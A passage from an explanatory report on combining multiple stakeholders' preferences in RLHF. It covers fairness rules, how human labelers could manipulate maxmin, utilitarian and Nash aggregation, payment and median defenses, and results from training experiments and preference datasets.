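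In the running example, the possible policies form a triangle with X, Y and Z at its corners, and shares of policies are measured by area. Stakeholder 1 prefers Y to about 45 percent of the policies, and stakeholder 2 prefers it to 80 percent. A Borda count adds these shares and picks Y, which scores 1.25 against 1 each for X and Z. Max-quantile fairness instead maximizes the smallest share. It picks the policy that chooses Y 86 percent of the time and X otherwise, which each stakeholder prefers to 59 percent of the alternatives.

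Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives every stakeholder a share of at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, no matter how many stakeholders there are or how much they disagree. With one prompt and three responses, the guarantee is 4/9. They also adapt a rule under which any x percent of the stakeholders can together veto x percent of the policies, and prove that at least one policy always remains, up to a small margin of error.

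By Arrow's theorem, a method that avoids both dictators and comparisons between stakeholders' rewards must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the max-quantile method does. Adding the response W, worth (−91, 1), changes its policy from 14 percent X to 16 percent Z, with Y making up the rest in both cases. This change is much smaller than on the 0-to-1 scale, where adding W switches both the utilitarian and maxmin rules from Y to Z.

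A more basic objection is that shares of policies don't show who is badly off. D'Aspremont and Gevers criticize the ordinary Borda count with an example. Three people have equal claims to a cake, but every available division gives the first person less than a third and splits the rest equally between the other two. The other two want the first to get less, so the Borda count gives the first person as little as possible, and so does the version based on shares of policies. Max-quantile fairness would give the first person a sixth and the others five twelfths each, although maxmin would favor more equal divisions that are available.

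Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules in a simulation in which an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at a time and each stakeholder cares about different warehouses. With one stakeholder per warehouse, they measured inequality using the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. It was 0.44 for the utilitarian rule, 0.29 for leximin and 0.02 for both max-quantile fairness and the Borda count. However, they multiplied each stakeholder's penalties by a random factor, then measured inequality on a 0-to-1 scale that removes that factor. The utilitarian and leximin rules treated these factors as real differences in what was at stake, and ignoring them would have been a mistake if they had been real.

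The simulation had 243 states and six actions, and Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of stakeholders, states or actions will require better algorithms. Language models pose a further problem because almost all possible policies produce gibberish. Every stakeholder would prefer any sensible policy to nearly all of the possible ones, so the shares would hardly distinguish one sensible policy from another. A developer would first need a list of sensible responses, as with a random disagreement point.

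## How stakeholders can manipulate each rule

Stakeholders who know how a developer will combine their reward models may misreport their preferences to influence the result. A rule is strategyproof if no stakeholder can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The definition only covers misreporting by one stakeholder at a time, so a coordinated group may still be able to manipulate a strategyproof rule.

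Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt an equivalent test from the economists Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. If everyone else's reports are fixed, a stakeholder can bring about a certain set of policies by changing their own report. A rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gets the stakeholder their favorite policy in that set. The maxmin, utilitarian and Nash rules all fail this test.

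### A different lie for each rule

The table shows one successful lie under each rule in the running example, when the policy must choose a single response.

| Rule | Honest choice | Liar | Reported values of X, Y, Z | New choice | True value to the liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Z | Stakeholder 1 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.35 | X | 9 instead of 3.5 |
| Utilitarian | X | Stakeholder 2 | 10, 30, 35 | Z | 3.5 instead of 1 |
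| Nash | Y | Stakeholder 1 | 9, 0.5, 0 | X | 9 instead of 6 |

Under maxmin, stakeholder 1 reports every reward divided by 10 and so appears to be the worst off whatever the policy does. Stakeholder 1 also benefits from only halving the rewards, which gets Y, worth 6. Under the utilitarian rule, stakeholder 2 reports every reward multiplied by 10, and any multiplier above 5 would have the same effect.

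When all rewards are positive, a stakeholder can lie safely without knowing what anyone else wants, because shrinking their rewards under maxmin or inflating them under the utilitarian rule never gets them a worse policy than honesty would. The other stakeholder can respond with the same lie. If stakeholder 1 also multiplies their rewards by 10, the utilitarian choice returns to X, and if stakeholder 2 divides theirs by 100, the maxmin choice returns to Z. The utilitarian rule therefore favors whoever reports the largest rewards, and maxmin favors whoever reports the smallest.

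The Nash rule ignores the units of each stakeholder's rewards, so neither lie works under it. Stakeholder 1 instead has to distort the relative values of the responses by claiming that the compromise is nearly worthless. If the policy can mix responses, the lie in the table leads to 70 percent X and 30 percent Z, which is worth 7.35 to stakeholder 1. Reporting Y at 2 instead of 0.5 works better, because the rule then gives X 61 percent of the time and Y otherwise, which is worth about 7.8.

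No lie of this kind can get stakeholder 1 more than 7.875, because the Nash rule guarantees each of two honest stakeholders at least half of the most they could get. But the guarantee holds only if nobody reports a response as worse than the disagreement point. If stakeholder 1 claims that Y is worth −10 and Z −15, the Nash policy always chooses X. A developer can block this lie by counting negative gains as zero. Stakeholder 1 could also lie about the disagreement point itself. Falsely claiming an alternative worth 5 would get stakeholder 1 as much as a real one would, 7.75.

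When both stakeholders hide their support for the compromise, they can lose it. Suppose stakeholder 1 reports (9, 0.5, 0) for X, Y and Z, and stakeholder 2 reports (0, 1, 3.5). The Nash rule then chooses X or Z with equal probability, which is worth 6.25 to stakeholder 1 and 2.25 to stakeholder 2. Choosing Y 92 percent of the time and X otherwise would leave stakeholder 1's expected reward unchanged but would raise stakeholder 2's to 2.83.

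### Lying through comparisons

Stakeholders usually submit comparisons, not numbers. When answering honestly, Stakeholder 2 chooses Y over X 88 percent of the time, and can exaggerate this preference by choosing Y every time. The developer's penalty on large rewards limits how strong the preference then appears. Stakeholder 1 can make a preference look weaker by answering more randomly, for example by choosing X over Y 57 percent of the time instead of 95 percent. These answers look the same as those of an unusually decisive or careless person, so the developer can't identify a liar from the comparisons alone.

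Random answers shrink the gaps between stakeholder 1's rewards but don't lower their overall level, which comparisons don't determine. How well the maxmin lie works therefore depends on how the developer sets the zero point. Suppose zero is each stakeholder's average reward under a reference policy that gives X, Y and Z equally often. With honest reports, the maxmin policy is worth 6.4 to stakeholder 1, and no lie can raise this above 6.75. The reference policy always gives everyone a gain of zero, so a policy that maximizes the smallest gain can't leave an honest stakeholder 2 below their reference value of 2.5.

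People can also invent stakeholders. Copies of a real stakeholder add weight to that person's preferences under the utilitarian rule, but an invented stakeholder has to be hard to please to change the maxmin choice. Adding the earlier stakeholder whom no policy could satisfy moved that choice from Z to X, so stakeholder 1 would gain from setting up fake accounts that answer as this person would. An algorithm that infers groups from comparisons might treat the accounts as a real minority.

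### The proof that MaxMin-RLHF is manipulable

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with two labelers and two responses to prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. Each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of two features. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). The proof ignores the KL penalty and assumes enough data to learn the reported weights exactly.

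| | Weights | Reward for a | Reward for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest | (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, honest | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Labeler 1, lying | (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |

With honest reports, the lowest reward is 1/2 under a and 3/8 under b, so the max-min rule picks a. If labeler 1, who doesn't care about the second feature, pretends to dislike it, the lowest reported reward under a falls to 0 and the rule switches to b. This raises labeler 1's true reward from 1/2 to 3/4.

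The proof considers only policies that always give the same response. If the policy can randomize between responses, the same lie makes it give b with probability 4/7. Labeler 1 then gets 9/14, or about 0.64, which is still more than honesty would yield. Labeler 1 can get the full 3/4 by halving the false weights to (1/2, −1/2), which means pretending to be worse off as well as faking the dislike.

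### One liar against a hundred

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single liar can destroy nearly all the total reward under the utilitarian version of Zhong and colleagues' algorithm. An example of their construction has 101 labelers and weight vectors of length at most 1.

Under the utilitarian rule, one labeler can sharply reduce the true total reward by lying, as an example with two responses and three features shows. Response a scores about 0.9999 on the first feature and zero on the others. Response b scores zero on the first, 0.01 on the second and about 0.99995 on the third. A hundred honest labelers each give the first feature a weight of 0.01 and ignore the rest, so their total reward from a is about 1. One more labeler cares only about the second feature and gets 0.01 from b. This labeler claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, although nobody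 values it. The reported total for b is then 0.99995, just above the 0.9999 for a, so the policy switches to b and the true total falls from about 1 to 0.01. Lowering b's score on the second feature brings the true total as close to zero as one likes.

The liar wins because each honest labeler uses only a hundredth of the permitted scale. If the developer rescaled everyone's weights to a length of 1, the totals would be about 100 for a and about 1 for b. The example is a good reason not to trust the size of reported rewards, but it doesn't imply that one person can always overrule a hundred.

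### Why strategyproof rules lose reward

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that manipulation is almost unavoidable in voting. Their theorem covers rules that let voters rank the options in any order, let at least three options win, and don't use chance. Every such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favorite, or open to manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that the theorem also applies to voting rules that a neural network has learned.

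Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show that strategyproof training is limited. They turn each voting problem into a training problem by treating every option as a response. A labeler's favorite response is worth 1 to them, their second choice is worth almost 1, and everything else is worth almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow one labeler or choose from at most two of the responses.

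Both possibilities can greatly reduce the total reward. A dictator's favorite response may be worthless to everyone else, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite. With k labelers, the policy then achieves a total of about 1 when it could have achieved nearly k. If the method only ever chooses between two fixed responses, everyone may want a third, and the total is close to zero. A strategyproof method therefore can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best total reward, or 1 percent with 100 labelers. More data can't improve this, because the limit holds even if the developer learns the reported preferences perfectly.

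The bound also covers policies that randomize. Suppose each of k labelers has a different favorite that no one else likes, and they all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each. Letting a randomly drawn labeler decide would never produce the shared second choice, so the total would be 1 instead of nearly k.

### Taking the median

Some methods avoid the bound by assuming more about preferences or policies. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose one based on the median. If three labelers give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 9, the average is 4 and the median is 2. If the third labeler claims a weight of 90 instead, the average rises to 31 but the median stays at 2.

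The pessimistic median algorithm estimates each labeler's weights and forms a set of plausible values around each estimate. For every combination of plausible weights, it takes the median weight for each feature across labelers. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

The method requires that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently. The best policy then makes a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if that weight is negative. With perfect information, this is a majority vote on the direction of each feature, and nobody gains by voting against their own preference. With limited data, an estimation error can change the sign of a median, so a labeler may sometimes gain by lying. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler halves the bound on that gain.

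The independence assumption fails in the running example, because making X more likely makes Y or Z less likely. It would often fail for language models too, since an answer can't be both as short and as thorough as possible.

The median also ignores how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, the median user loses a point when the model mentions the grant, so the policy omits it, although mentioning it would raise average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that the loss in welfare vanishes with enough labelers and enough data from each. But their proof requires the median weight to approach the average as the number of labelers grows. It does when preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in the Pell Grant example, however many labelers there are.

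### Drawing lots and voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues study two methods that are exactly strategyproof in their model. Each is also unanimous, meaning that when everyone has the same preferences, the method chooses the best policy for those preferences.

Random dictatorship, the lottery that served earlier as a possible disagreement point, gives stakeholders no reason to lie. A stakeholder's report matters only if that stakeholder wins the draw, so lying can only hurt them. In the running example, the stakeholders get exactly what they got under the Nash rule when both lied. A developer doesn't have to train a separate model for each person, because a single model that randomizes its answers can match the lottery's average results exactly or as closely as desired.

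In the other method, people vote separately on each query, choosing between two possible responses to a prompt. More votes for a response can never make the policy less likely to give it. The size of someone's reported preference has no effect, so exaggerating it is useless, and a vote on one query doesn't affect any other query.

Simple majority voting would always leave out the Pell Grant. But the developer can set a different threshold for each query and keep the rule strategyproof, as long as the thresholds don't depend on the votes. For example, a rule that includes financial aid information unless 90 percent of voters object would include the grant. The developer would then have to judge how much is at stake for the people who need the information, because the votes no longer show it.

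These methods are consistent with the 1/k bound, which limits only how much reward a strategyproof method can guarantee. When no reward is negative, random dictatorship meets the bound exactly. It gives each of k people a 1/k chance of getting their own best response, so the expected total reward is at least 1/k of the sum of everyone's best rewards. No policy can achieve a total higher than that sum.

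That guarantee disappears when one person's gain can cancel another's loss, as in the earlier cases where a lottery over people achieves almost none of the best total. Voting on each query avoids dictatorship because each vote has only two options, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only when there are at least three. But voting can still lose reward because it ignores how strongly people prefer one option to the other.

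The worst case may be rare in practice. In their four datasets of human choices, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible total, and lost less where majorities were larger.

### Charging for influence

Payments can make the utilitarian rule strategyproof while still using information about how strongly stakeholders prefer each outcome. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Each stakeholder pays the amount by which their participation lowers everyone else's total reward.

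Suppose one point in the running example is worth one dollar. Without stakeholder 1, the policy would give Z, worth $3.50 to stakeholder 2. With stakeholder 1, it gives X, worth only $1 to stakeholder 2, so stakeholder 1 pays the $2.50 difference and keeps a net gain of $6.50. Stakeholder 2's honest report doesn't change the choice, so stakeholder 2 pays nothing. If stakeholder 2 instead multiplies every reward by 10 to get Z, stakeholder 1 drops from $9 to $3.50. Stakeholder 2 must then pay $5.50 for a response worth $3.50, losing $2 when an honest report would have left it with a gain of $1.

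In general, what a stakeholder keeps after paying equals the group's total reward minus an amount that stakeholder can't influence, so everyone wants the developer to maximize the true total. Sun and colleagues extend this to training with a KL penalty and to groups that might lie about their size. They also prove that, under such a penalty, any other payments that ensure honesty can differ from these only by a charge that doesn't depend on the payer's own report.

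To calculate the payments exactly, the developer has to train one extra model for each stakeholder, without that stakeholder's input. Comparing the final model with saved checkpoints takes less compute but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Stopping the extra training runs early preserves the guarantee but may make some payments negative, so the developer would owe those stakeholders money.

Sun and colleagues note that their method doesn't extend to the Nash rule or MaxMin-RLHF, whose objectives are not sums. No payments can make maxmin strategyproof when stakeholders care about their reward minus what they pay, because payments charge people for influence and maxmin gives more influence to people who have less to gain from it. Suppose stakeholder 1's true rewards from X, Y and Z are $9, $6 and $3.50, in which case maxmin gives Z. If they are a tenth of that, it gives X. To stop someone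 with the larger rewards from claiming the smaller ones, X must cost at least $5.50 more than Z. But to stop someone with the smaller rewards from claiming the larger ones, X must cost at most $0.55 more, so no payments can do both.

The Nash rule has the same problem. It selects Y if stakeholder 1's rewards are $9, $6 and $3.50, and X if they are $0.90, $0.05 and $0. With single responses, X would have to cost at least $3 more than Y but also at most $0.85 more, which is impossible.

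In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) design payments for labelers who report probabilities instead of comparisons. In their example, one labeler gives two answers probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, while everyone else gives them 20 and 80. A rule that takes the lowest probability for each answer gets 20 and 40 percent, which it rescales to 1/3 and 2/3. If the first labeler instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the result exactly matches that labeler's original 60 and 40 percent.

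Park and colleagues' payments ensure honesty for a family of averaging rules, some of them close to this minimum rule. This is consistent with the argument about maxmin, because Park and colleagues assume labelers want the result to be close to their own probabilities. They measure closeness differently for each rule, so that the rule minimizes total dissatisfaction and is again utilitarian.

Charging stakeholders is reasonable when companies or hospitals share the cost of training a model, as in the settings Sun and colleagues have in mind. It is harder to justify for a public model, since rich people can pay more for the same influence. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax labelers or that a company could adjust their pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, so they use the median instead.

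### Which lies normalization prevents

Normalization is a simpler defense. On the 0-to-1 scale, for example, multiplying or dividing all of one's rewards by 10 has no effect. Stakeholders can still lie about their rewards for the responses between their best and their worst. The next table gives one lie for each of five procedures under the utilitarian rule, with single responses. In every case, the rule chooses Y if everyone reports honestly.

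| Procedure | Lie | New choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards add up to 1 | Stakeholder 1 claims to value only X | X |
| Fraction of one's own best reward | Stakeholder 1 claims to value only X | X |
| Worst response at 0, best at 1 | Stakeholder 1 claims that Y is as bad as Z | X and Z tie |
| Average at 0, standard deviation of 1 | Stakeholder 2 claims that Y is halfway between X and Z | Z |
| Win rate against the reference policy | Stakeholder 1 always chooses X and picks at random between Y and Z | X |

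The 0-to-1 scale resists manipulation best here. Stakeholder 1 can't raise X's total above 1 or lower Z's below 1, so a lie can at most tie X with Z. Lying also gains stakeholder 1 little under maxmin on this scale. If the policy can mix responses, stakeholder 1 gets about 6.8 by being honest and at most about 7.1 by understating Y.

But this scale also gives stakeholders a reason to hide extreme dislikes. As before, adding W, which stakeholder 1 detests, changes the utilitarian choice to Z when everyone reports honestly. If stakeholder 1 claims that W is no worse than Z, the choice becomes Y. The lie is safe only because nobody else wants W. If enough others did, the rule might choose W.

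Lies about relative values can backfire in other ways. In the last row of the table, stakeholder 1 might try to reduce Y's chances even further by always choosing Z over Y. This raises Z's win rate so much that Z wins, and stakeholder 1 gets 3.5 instead of the 6 it would get by being honest. The same is true of pooled RLHF, which ranks responses by their average win rates. With normalization, stakeholders therefore need to know what others want in order to lie successfully, which they don't need without it.

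When training includes a KL penalty, a stakeholder can nearly always gain by slightly misreporting their rewards. The penalty typically keeps every response's probability above zero, so even a stakeholder whose favorite response is already the most likely can gain by making it more likely. Sun and colleagues study rewards that are never negative and that either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1. Without payments, any stakeholder who prefers some responses to others, and whose lowest reward is above zero, can gain by reporting that reward as lower than it is, whatever the others report.

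### Evidence of strategic labeling

Sun and colleagues tested whether such lies would benefit a group in real training. They combined versions of the language model Llama-2 7B, using one pair of reward models for harmlessness and humor and another for the quality and faithfulness of summaries. In each case, one simulated group either overstated its size or reported its own reward minus part of the other group's. Both lies increased the group's reward when there were no payments, but honesty was best once payments were added. Because no people took part, the experiment doesn't measure how often labelers would lie.

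The rest of the case is mostly theoretical. Park and colleagues mention online ratings, where users may give extreme scores to move the average, and Kleine Buening and colleagues describe labelers who might promote their own political views. Neither paper measures how often this happens. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* includes among its unsolved problems how to make voting rules robust against coalitions of realistic size with limited information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes research on MaxMin-RLHF and similar methods as partly still in preprint and not yet settled practice, so few people may have had a chance to manipulate these rules.

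The risk of manipulation probably depends on who supplies the comparisons. Contractors who label thousands of responses for pay have little reason to care about the final policy and may not know how the developer will use their answers. Companies, political groups or hospital departments that negotiate over a shared model have a stake in the result and a reason to study the rule. A developer could measure the problem by explaining the aggregation rule to a random half of the labelers and checking whether their answers are more extreme or more random than the other half's.

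## What training experiments and surveys have found

Several research teams have trained language models with the maxmin rule or a close variant. They used models far smaller than today's leading ones and simulated the stakeholders with software. Other researchers have used real people's recorded preferences to calculate how different rules would affect them, or have asked people which compromise they prefer.

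### MaxMin-RLHF against pooled training

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues compared MaxMin-RLHF with pooled RLHF in two experiments. The smaller one trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80 percent of users preferred positive reviews and 20 percent preferred short ones. A sentiment classifier determined the majority's choices, and the minority always chose the shorter text. The pooled model produced positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin-RLHF model produced positive, short ones.

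This is an easy test because the two groups barely disagree. The majority doesn't care about length and the minority doesn't care about tone, so a short, positive review can satisfy both. The test doesn't include the case that makes the maxmin rule controversial, where some people must give up a lot so that others gain a little.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the users. Each of the three datasets (P1, P2 and P3) had two groups of users with different preferences, with 30 users per group for training and 10 for testing. The expectation-maximization algorithm sorted all the users into the right groups within four rounds.

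Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how often a pooled reward model correctly predicted users' choices on P1 as the minority shrank.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. Most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred at 2:1, so pooling can fail even a sizable minority.

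They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The next table gives the win rates in percent. The first group listed is the majority under 10:1 pooling.

| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

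Compared with 10:1 pooling, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points and the majority's slightly. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the separate reward models from evenly split groups, so 1:1 pooling is probably the fairer comparison. Compared with 1:1 pooling, the gains are at most 2 points for the first group and 2 to 8 for the second. With only 50 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain most of these smaller gains.

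The experiment also can't show that the maxmin rule itself helped, because it compared maxmin only with pooling. A policy trained on the sum of the same two reward models might have done as well as the maxmin policy for both groups, but the experiment didn't include one.

Another weakness is that GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the results, so a policy could win by suiting GPT-4's idea of each group. The judging did at least treat the groups separately. A judge that gives one overall score for several users has to weigh them against each other implicitly, and the weights could change from one answer to the next.

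### Minimum, average and adaptive weights

A more direct test keeps the groups' rewards the same and changes only how they are combined. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) ran this test in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They used a federated setting, where each group keeps its data private and sends only reward scores to a central server. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, which supplied 2,554 multiple-choice questions.

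The model, Gemma-2-2B, had to predict how people would answer each question. In one task it gave a probability for each answer, and in the other it ranked the answers by popularity. Each country's reward measured how close the prediction came to that country's answers, as estimated by a small model trained on the survey. The server combined the countries' rewards for each question by taking their minimum, maximum or average, or by using an adaptive weighting that favored countries with low rewards so far.

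The average corresponds to the utilitarian rule, and the minimum corresponds to a version of maxmin applied to each question separately. The study did not include the Nash rule.

In the probability task, the choice of aggregation method made little difference. When training minimized the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, the worst-served country's distance was 0.06 under the minimum, the average and the adaptive weights, and 0.07 under the maximum. The methods differed a little more in the ranking task. The scores below come from training on the Borda score, which here gives credit for each answer ranked in the right position, with more credit near the top.

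| Combination | Average over countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Plain averaging did best for the worst-served country, and taking the minimum did worst. The paper's discussion says the worst-served country scored 0.61 under adaptive weights, but the results table lists 0.61 as the average. The differences are small, and Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that these surveys may make it unusually easy to satisfy all the groups at once.

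The same team ran a larger comparison the next year. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, tested three models with between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters, and added a survey of American demographic groups. Their adaptive method keeps a running average h of each group's reward, in which the latest round counts for 20 percent, and gives the group a weight proportional to

exp(−h / 0.1).

A group with a running average of 0.7 gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group with 0.8. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal on each question, the method switches to a plain average.

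The next table shows the international survey results. Each cell gives the average score across countries, followed by the score of the worst-served country. Higher scores are better, but the two tasks use different scales.

| Task and model | Minimum | Average | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, Gemma-2-2B | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Probabilities, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.848, 0.834 |
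| Probabilities, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.824, 0.809 |
| Ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| Ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| Ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.442, 0.429 |

In the ranking task, maximizing the minimum gave the worst-off group a better result than maximizing the average did, for all three models on both surveys. The effect on the average varied a lot. For Llama on the international survey, the worst-off country gained 0.014 while the average fell by 0.075, the kind of trade Harsanyi objected to. For Gemma, both the worst-off group's result and the average were better. In the probability task, maximizing the minimum had no consistent advantage over maximizing the average, even for the worst-off group.

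Adaptive weights beat both alternatives in every row of the table. They did less well on the American survey. In its ranking task, the minimum gave the worst-served group a slightly higher score than adaptive weights did, both for Llama (0.294 against 0.285) and for Qwen (0.237 against 0.230). In its probability task, the minimum gave Qwen a higher average (0.823 against 0.780).

Srewa and colleagues also report a fairness index, which is 1 when every group gets the same reward on every question. For Gemma in the international probability task, it was 0.9995 after training on the minimum and 0.9695 after training on the average. These figures imply that the countries' rewards on a typical question varied by about 2 percent of their mean in the first case and 18 percent in the second. Yet the worst-served country's average score was almost the same in both cases, at 0.808 and 0.812 respectively.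 This can happen when different countries get low rewards on different questions, so that their averages end up similar.

The index may not be very reliable, though. On that task, the gap between the minimum and the average is between 0.030 and 0.032 for all three models and all three measures of closeness. Such a uniform gap is hard to explain when the training runs were so different.

### How training on the minimum can hurt the worst-off

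Training on the minimum can leave the worst-served group with less than another method does, even though, by definition, no policy has a higher minimum than the maxmin policy. The cause must be a mismatch between what training maximized and what the test measured, training that fell short of its goal, or chance.

The server took the minimum separately for each question, but the test averaged each group's scores over all questions before finding the lowest. In the earlier example with two equally common prompts, taking the minimum prompt by prompt leads to the compromise worth 0.4 to each stakeholder, although taking turns would give each 0.5. Maximizing a weighted sum, with any weights between 0.4 and 0.6, selects the one-sided response on each prompt, so each stakeholder averages 0.5.

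Adaptive weights are in fact closer to MaxMin-RLHF's objective than the per-question minimum is. Apart from some details of the formula, they push the policy toward the highest value of a "soft minimum" of the groups' average rewards:

S(V) = −T · log[(exp(−V₁/T) + … + exp(−Vₙ/T)) / n], with T = 0.1.

A small gain to one group raises S by that gain times the group's adaptive weight. For averages of 0.8 and 0.7, S is about 0.738, between the minimum of 0.7 and the mean of 0.75. As T approaches zero, S approaches the minimum. The success of adaptive weights is therefore evidence against taking the minimum question by question, but not against applying maxmin to average rewards.

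Training may also have failed to find the maxmin policy. Srewa and colleagues point out that the minimum uses only one group's reward at each step, so learning may stall once that group improves. Llama's ranking results fit this explanation. Before reinforcement learning, when the model had only learned to copy the most common answer to each question, it scored 0.461 on average and 0.450 for the worst-served country. Training on the minimum lowered these scores to 0.451 and 0.431, so it did not find the maxmin policy.

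The results come without margins of error, so chance is harder to rule out. The adaptive weights should also have been fairly close to equal by the end of training. Gemma's worst-served country finished only 0.018 below the average in the probability task, which would give it about 1.2 times the weight of a typical country. It is unclear why weights this close to equal would do so much better than plain averaging. For Qwen, plain averaging ended at 0.726, slightly below the 0.730 the model scored before reinforcement learning, which looks more like a failed training run than a flaw in the utilitarian rule. Repeating each run several times would show how much of the difference is real.

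### Results at different exponents

Xiong and Singh tested their projection method with power-mean exponents of 0.5 and minus infinity. They used Llama 2 7B, with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor in place of stakeholders. They ran the method for seven rounds and estimated the values in each round from 100 samples.

Xiong and Singh measured how far each policy's values were from a target at an exponent of 0.5. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the projection method ended 0.015 away. Two methods designed for weighted sums ended 0.078 and 0.103 away, and training directly on the combined reward ended 1.314 away. The projection method came closest in nine of the ten settings they tried.

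An arbitrary zero point can cause problems in practice. Xiong and Singh suggest that direct training may have done so badly because it replaced negative rewards with zero. The formula for this exponent requires rewards that are never negative, but the reward models often gave negative scores. After the replacement, a response that scores −3 gets the same reward as one that scores −1, so the policy has no reason to move from the first to the second.

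At minus infinity, where the goal is the highest minimum, they compared their method with MaxMin-RLHF.

| Objectives | Projection method | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, humor | 1.097, 1.297 | 1.530, 1.146 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.034, 0.497 | −0.135, 0.393 |

Xiong and Singh conclude that their method performs better, but each method has the higher minimum in one row. The utilitarian rule would also rank MaxMin-RLHF higher in the first row and the projection method higher in the second. The experiment therefore compares two ways of pursuing the same goal and gives no reason to prefer one exponent to another. The results at 0.5 have the same limitation, because a method that optimizes a weighted sum will tend to miss a target defined by a different exponent.

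### Who loses when the preferences are real

Wojtowicz and colleagues studied real people's preferences but did not train a language model. They fitted a reward model to each person's choices and calculated how each rule would affect that person. One of their four datasets, Community Alignment, contains more than 200,000 comparisons of language model responses by over 3,000 people in five countries. The researchers kept the 2,387 people who had made at least 20 comparisons and described each response by 15 features.

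The utilitarian rule, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship all left some of these people worse off than random choices would have. The harm grew as choices became more decisive, because a policy that always picks the winner gives some people much more and others much less. A policy that often picks the less popular response gives everyone something.

Welfare floors limited such harm but lowered average welfare, mostly because a few people's floors were hard to reach. Leaving any one of these people out of the calculation would have made everyone else better off. The pattern was similar when the floors allowed each person to lose up to 5 percent of the most they could have gained.

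The other three datasets cover kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, and the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. They differ greatly in size. The food data come from 19 people who made 45 choices each, while the people in the kidney data made about 400 each.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much total welfare random dictatorship loses compared with the utilitarian optimum on the four datasets. The loss was 15.7 percent for kidneys, 26.0 percent for Community Alignment, 31.0 percent for food and 41.8 percent for the Moral Machine. A developer who chooses random dictatorship to discourage lying therefore gives up a substantial part of total welfare, though far less than in the worst case. When choices were decisive, random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly than either the utilitarian optimum or pooled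 RLHF did.

These figures depend on how well the fitted reward models describe people. The models correctly predicted 74.5 percent of choices not used to fit them for Community Alignment and only 60.1 percent for the Moral Machine, where guessing would be right half the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried a more flexible model that did not require a feature's value to rise in a straight line. If that model were correct, maximizing the total under the simpler one would lose at most 4 percent of total welfare in any dataset. But in Community Alignment, the two models' estimates of each person's welfare correlated at only 0.79. The totals are therefore more reliable than claims about which individuals a policy harms, which both maxmin and floors depend on.

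The calculations also treat the sizes of different people's fitted preferences as directly comparable, so a different normalization could change who appears to lose under the utilitarian optimum.

### Which compromises people prefer

*Intuitions of Compromise* asked participants in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted advice on three proposals, and to choose the "best compromise". Each proposal would affect three equally large groups. The benefits were shorter waits for an appointment, shorter journeys, lower costs or longer lives.

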